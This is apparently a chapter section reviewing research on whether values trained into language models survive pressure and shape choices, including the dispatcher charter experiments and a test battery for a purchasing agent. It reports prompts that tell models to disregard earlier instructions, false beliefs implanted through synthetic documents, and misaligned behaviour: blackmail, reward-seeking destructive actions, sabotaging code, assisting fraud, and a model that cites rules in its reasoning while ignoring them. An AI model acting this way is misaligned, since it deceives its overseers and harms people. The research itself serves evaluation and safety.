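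A retention test can check for such a trace by measuring how quickly the model relearns the value. After the later training, the researcher trains the treated model and the control on the same small amount of the original value data and counts how many training steps each needs to reach a chosen score. Both should start with similar scores, because a model that is already ahead would get there sooner. If the treated model learns clearly faster, some effect of the earlier training remains. This suggests that a little replay would restore a wanted value, and it is a reason to keep testing for an unwanted one after every later round of fine-tuning.

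## Testing whether a value survives pressure and guides choices

A model can keep stating a value after the value has stopped affecting what it does. For example, later fine-tuning may change how a model fills in purchase orders but not how it talks about purchasing, so it still gives the old answers when asked about its values.

Researchers test whether a value survives pressure by, for example, giving the model a prompt that argues against it. They test whether the value guides choices by giving the model decisions in which that value and some other motive lead to different choices.

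### Contrary prompts and steering

Liu and colleagues put three kinds of pressure on their politically trained Llama models without changing any weights. In the first test, they added a statement attributing the other party's most common answer to some source. In the second, they instructed the model to disregard earlier instructions and pick that answer. In the third, they steered the model with a vector representing the difference between the two parties' answers. The table gives the flip rate, the share of answers that switched to the other party's, for models that had gone through two training stages.

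| First leaning and final leaning | Attributed opinion | Instruction to switch | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then Democratic | 9% | 39% | 30% |
| Democratic, still Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Neutral, then Republican | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Republican, still Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% |

Models that ended with the same leaning differed a good deal in how stable that leaning was. Those that started out neutral were generally the easiest to shift, while a clear initial leaning made a model harder to shift, even if later training had reversed it.

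In the third row, models that went from Republican to Democratic hardly reacted to any of the three kinds of pressure, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have rated them among the most stable. But when Liu and colleagues scaled down the last training stage, as described in the previous section, 59% of these models' answers switched back.

A low flip rate can also mean that a model has stopped responding to instructions in general. Liu and colleagues trained base models to answer survey questions by number, so the models had little practice following instructions. A simple check is to add a harmless instruction, such as always choosing the first option, and see whether the model follows it.

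### Instructions to drop a character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the 11 characters described earlier held up under pressure in ordinary conversation. Their small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models first answered 500 prompts in character. The models then answered the same prompts eight more times, each time with a different added instruction to break character, such as one to ignore any role-play and reply as their real selves. A classifier trained on the first set of answers predicted which character each new answer came from.

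The researchers compared four ways of producing a character. System prompts were particularly brittle, and models using them often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning gave the best results on average, and the full method, which adds training on the model's own writing about itself, did better than distillation alone.

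Steering also made the writing worse. A judge model rated the fully trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. One steered response, meant to be sarcastic, turned into capital letters and long chains of hyphenated words.

In a second test, the original model gave the first reply in its usual style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained with distillation alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models. A model evidently tends to imitate its earlier replies, so one lapse in a long conversation could lead to others.

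These tests mostly measure how a model speaks. Many of the 11 characters, such as the poetic and sarcastic ones, are styles more than values, and the published scores average over all of them. A model could also keep a loving tone throughout while its advice changed.

### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a broader set of tests for facts. They wanted to know whether a model that repeats an implanted falsehood treats it like something it learned in pretraining. They measured this "belief depth" by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements.

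Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news items, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of web pages.

One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the claim, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a Claude model argue against the claim for four turns.

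Models with the system prompt used the claims widely but often gave them up when challenged. Direct edits rarely carried over to related tasks. Claims implanted through documents held up well when challenged and carried over well to related tasks, except for the most absurd ones. Letting a Qwen model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made no consistent difference.

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model's statements and behaviour can therefore also differ because it acts on a claim it rejects when asked.

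A model that consistently played along with a false claim might pass all of these tests. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. It classified most claims implanted through documents or prompts as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted claims and genuine knowledge, detected most implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

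Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts, not values. The probe has no obvious equivalent for values, because "promises matter more than savings" isn't true or false in the way an oven temperature is, but the challenges are easier to adapt. A researcher can tell a model that its last fine-tuning gave it a value it doesn't really hold, ask it to criticise an essay defending the value, or have another model argue against the value for several turns.

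### When the instruction should win

Resistance isn't always desirable, because an operator (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) may have good reasons to change the model's behaviour. For example, a museum that archives propaganda needs its moderation model to leave up posts it would normally remove.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure how often a model resists such changes. They first asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to decide without a policy whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate speech dataset. They then gave the models a more lenient or a stricter policy and counted how often the first decision changed.

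When the system prompt contained the policy, the models changed between 10% and 80% of the decisions counted as conflicts. The lowest rate was for Llama, on medical claims it had first allowed and then judged under the stricter policy. Fine-tuning on examples of the policy lowered the rate in six of eight conditions, but the researchers ran out of training examples in three of those six.

These figures probably exaggerate the resistance. Barreto and colleagues seem to have counted a conflict with the stricter policy whenever a model first allowed an item, although that policy would allow some of those items too. In each domain, the supposed conflicts with the two policies add up to all 500 items.

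In the hate speech test, Llama reversed 27 of its 127 decisions to allow a post, or 21%, after fine-tuning on the stricter policy. The published subgroup rates imply that 99 of the 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive, so the policy gave no reason to remove them. Llama followed the policy on 22 of the other 28, or 79%.

With the system prompt alone, Llama had changed 61 of the 127 decisions, so it must have removed at least 33 inoffensive posts. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model more accurate, although its score fell from 48% to 21%. A fairer measure would count only the items where the operator's policy requires a different decision, and report unnecessary changes separately.

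### From statements to choices

Some tests infer a model's values from its choices instead of asking about them. Maiya and colleagues gave their three models pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told them to adopt one without naming it. A judge then worked out the choice from the model's reply to an ordinary request. The average correlation between the models' resulting rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character.

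Training Llama on the deliberately malicious character, whose constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, also lowered its score on the ordinary exam questions in MMLU, from 67% to 54%. Training it on the loving character lowered the score by only about two points. But the malicious character hardly changed Qwen's score.

Minder and colleagues tested models with moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. Models trained on value reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Models given the reflections from the start also avoided risky choices more often than models given them only in midtraining, and this gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a small model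 to 19 in a larger one trained on more data.

In both tests, the model can follow the value without doing worse at the task. A harder test uses a task where following the value makes the result worse in some other way.

### The dispatcher experiments

Baines and colleagues built such a job around the trading-ship charter described earlier. The model acts as a dispatcher and assigns crews to trading runs. Under three of the charter's clauses, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has had fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The other four clauses rank the qualifying crews, starting with whichever has had the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions cost. The competing rule is to maximise profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total price.

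The two rules often give the same answer. In one training example, a run has a difficulty of 4, and a crew called Kest is the only one with enough skill. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next crew. The correct answer is "Kest" under either rule, so the example doesn't show which rule the dispatcher followed.

The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy only on unrelated text. After general instruction training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the main condition, the two rules gave the same answer in every example. In two other conditions, the researchers replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones in which the rules gave different answers and the training answer followed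 one of them. The table shows how often each copy then chose the charter's crew in new cases where the rules gave different answers.

| Documents | Rules always agree | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples left the choice of rule open, the charter documents gave the model a 53-point lead over the control. The 164 examples that favoured profit cut that lead to 8 points. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to about a billion helped little, and the model still followed the charter only 17% of the time. In the smaller Gemma models tested, the charter documents gave no clear advantage over the control when the same 2% of examples favoured profit.

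The effect was less complete in the other direction. After training on examples that favoured the charter, the profit-trained model still chose profit more often than the charter (46% to 38%), although Baines and colleagues write that 2% was enough to reverse the preference either way.

#### Why 2% was enough

The calculation used earlier for neutral answers in SFT also helps explain these results. Let $w$ be the probability that the model follows the charter when the rules disagree. Suppose that a share $a$ of the examples favours the charter, a share $b$ favours profit, and the rules agree in the rest. The part of the SFT loss that depends on $w$ is

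$$\ell(w) = -a\log w - b\log(1-w),$$

which is lowest at $w = a/(a+b)$. The examples in which the rules agree drop out, however many there are.

If the rules always agree, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the loss is flat, and $w$ can stay wherever the documents left it. If 2% of the examples favour profit and none favour the charter, the loss is lowest at $w = 0$. The profit rule then fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 8,028, so the evidence was more one-sided than 2% might sound. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured each rule, which puts the minimum at 0.5, and most of the documents' effect disappeared in that run too.

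#### What the model said in conversation

Baines and colleagues then questioned two charter-trained models, one from the run in which the rules always agreed and one from the run with 2% favouring profit. They gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the clauses, asked how they would pick a crew, and checked whether the charter's rules appeared in unrelated advice, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. They also asked general questions about rules and profit, including whether a company should honour its fairness policy towards one supplier when another is cheaper. The two models scored almost the same.

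This is partly because most of the fine-tuning examples contained a list of runs and crews and a one-line assignment, with no reasons given. Training on them changed which crew the model named but was unlikely to change how it talked about the charter.

The researchers point to a similar case in which a model trained to seek rewards took destructive actions to get them, yet looked normal in chat tests.

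#### Rising cost

In the main tests, the charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also ran tests with the price difference fixed at several levels. As the difference grew, the charter-trained model from the run in which the rules always agreed chose the charter's crew about equally often. After training on the 2% that favoured profit, the model chose it less and less often. Testing at a single price could therefore mislead readers about how far a model will follow a value.

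Telling a charter-trained Gemma model to follow the charter by name made no significant difference to its compliance, but putting the charter's full text in the prompt raised compliance.

#### Rules that nobody demonstrated

In the experiment described earlier, the documents had a weaker effect on compliance with the two undemonstrated clauses in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than in GLM-4.5-Air. One clause set a weekly limit on runs and the other was about deferred runs. The documents raised the Gemma model's compliance with them only from 26% to 37%. Every model, including the control, learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly.

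Worked examples in the documents also helped models follow the charter as a whole. In a smaller Gemma model, charter documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65% after fine-tuning in which the rules always agreed. Documents that only described the clauses raised it to 37%.

Baines and colleagues trained models on text about all the rules of "Python 4", an invented programming language, then on problems that used only some of those rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the practised rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. In the smallest model, use of the unpractised rules fell from 48% to 9%. Further training on part of a set of principles may therefore weaken the rest.

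#### Reinforcement learning

Baines and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, on a Gemma 4 model to which they had added the weight changes learned from the charter documents. Both rules again gave the same answer in every training case, so following either one earned the reward. Without reasoning before answering, the charter-trained model ended up only about 8 points ahead of the control, and both usually chose the cheaper crew. One possible reason is that comparing total prices is easier than applying several clauses in order, so the model learns to do that first under reinforcement learning.

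When the model reasoned, the charter documents helped moderately at first, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced the benefit. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some clauses or was ignoring them. Anyone who looked only for mentions of the charter would have thought the model was following it.

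### Why Anthropic's results look better

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that blackmail fell sharply after training on documents and stories, and that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used a similar quantity of documents, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain why the two results differ.

The later training is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with the documents. In the dispatcher experiment, the decisive 2% contradicted the documents on the same task the researchers then tested.

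The other 98% of the examples also matter. Baines and colleagues re-ran an earlier experiment on model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about a specification and then on responses that follow it. They replaced some of the responses used to train Qwen2.5-32B with ones that opposed the specification. They then tested the model for misaligned actions as an agent, as Anthropic had tested Claude.

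| Opposing responses | Misaligned actions with documents | Misaligned actions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The opposing responses did substantial damage, but they only reduced the documents' advantage from 38 points to 34. The other 98% of the responses demonstrated the specification, whereas in the dispatcher experiment the other 98% fitted either rule. With 20% opposing responses, however, the document-trained model misbehaved 67% of the time, about as often as the original model.

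The values also differed in how familiar they were to the model. Before any value training, a model has read a great deal about why blackmail is wrong, but nothing about the charter of an invented shipping company. Documents may be better at strengthening a familiar value than at establishing a new one against a familiar alternative, such as saving money.

Anthropic's best fine-tuning responses also explained the reasons for a decision, which most of the dispatcher examples did not. Baines and colleagues added phrases about the charter to the responses of a smaller model and found no strong effect. The phrases were short formulas, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from real explanations.

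Baines and colleagues caution that their methods rest on public information and that frontier companies probably have better ones. They also trained most versions only once and relied mainly on one simple setting. Their results show how documents can fail, but give little idea of how often this happens in commercial models.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

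### A test battery

Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent to keep its promises to suppliers even when another supplier is cheaper. Five tests would show whether the value holds under pressure and whether it affects what the agent buys.

| Test | What the company gives the agent | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same order as an email, a form and a table, with the suppliers in random order | The choice depends on the format |
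| Contrary prompt | A message urging it to break the promise and, in a separate run, a manager's notice that the supplier failed a safety inspection | It gives in to the first or ignores the second |
| Long conversation | Several turns of argument from another model, some starting with an untrained model's replies | It keeps the promise at first but not later |
| Costly choice | A promised supplier that costs 5%, 20% or 50% more | It keeps the promise much less often as the price rises |
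| Undemonstrated case | A kind of promise missing from the training examples, such as one about delivery dates | It keeps only the kinds of promise it practised |

The company should also run every test on an untreated control, and count only cases where keeping the promise and saving money lead to different orders. With 200 such cases at each price, the sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points either way. The tests should use the tools and forms the agent will have in deployment. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool definitions to these chats substantially reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the tasks didn't need the tools.

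The company should also ask the agent about promises in conversation and compare its answers with its orders. If the agent endorses the value but doesn't follow it, more documents about promises may not help much. The dispatcher results suggest adding examples in which the agent visibly gives something up to keep a promise. Training on 164 such examples raised charter-following from 37% to 77% in the GLM-4.5-Air control, which had not been trained on documents about the charter.
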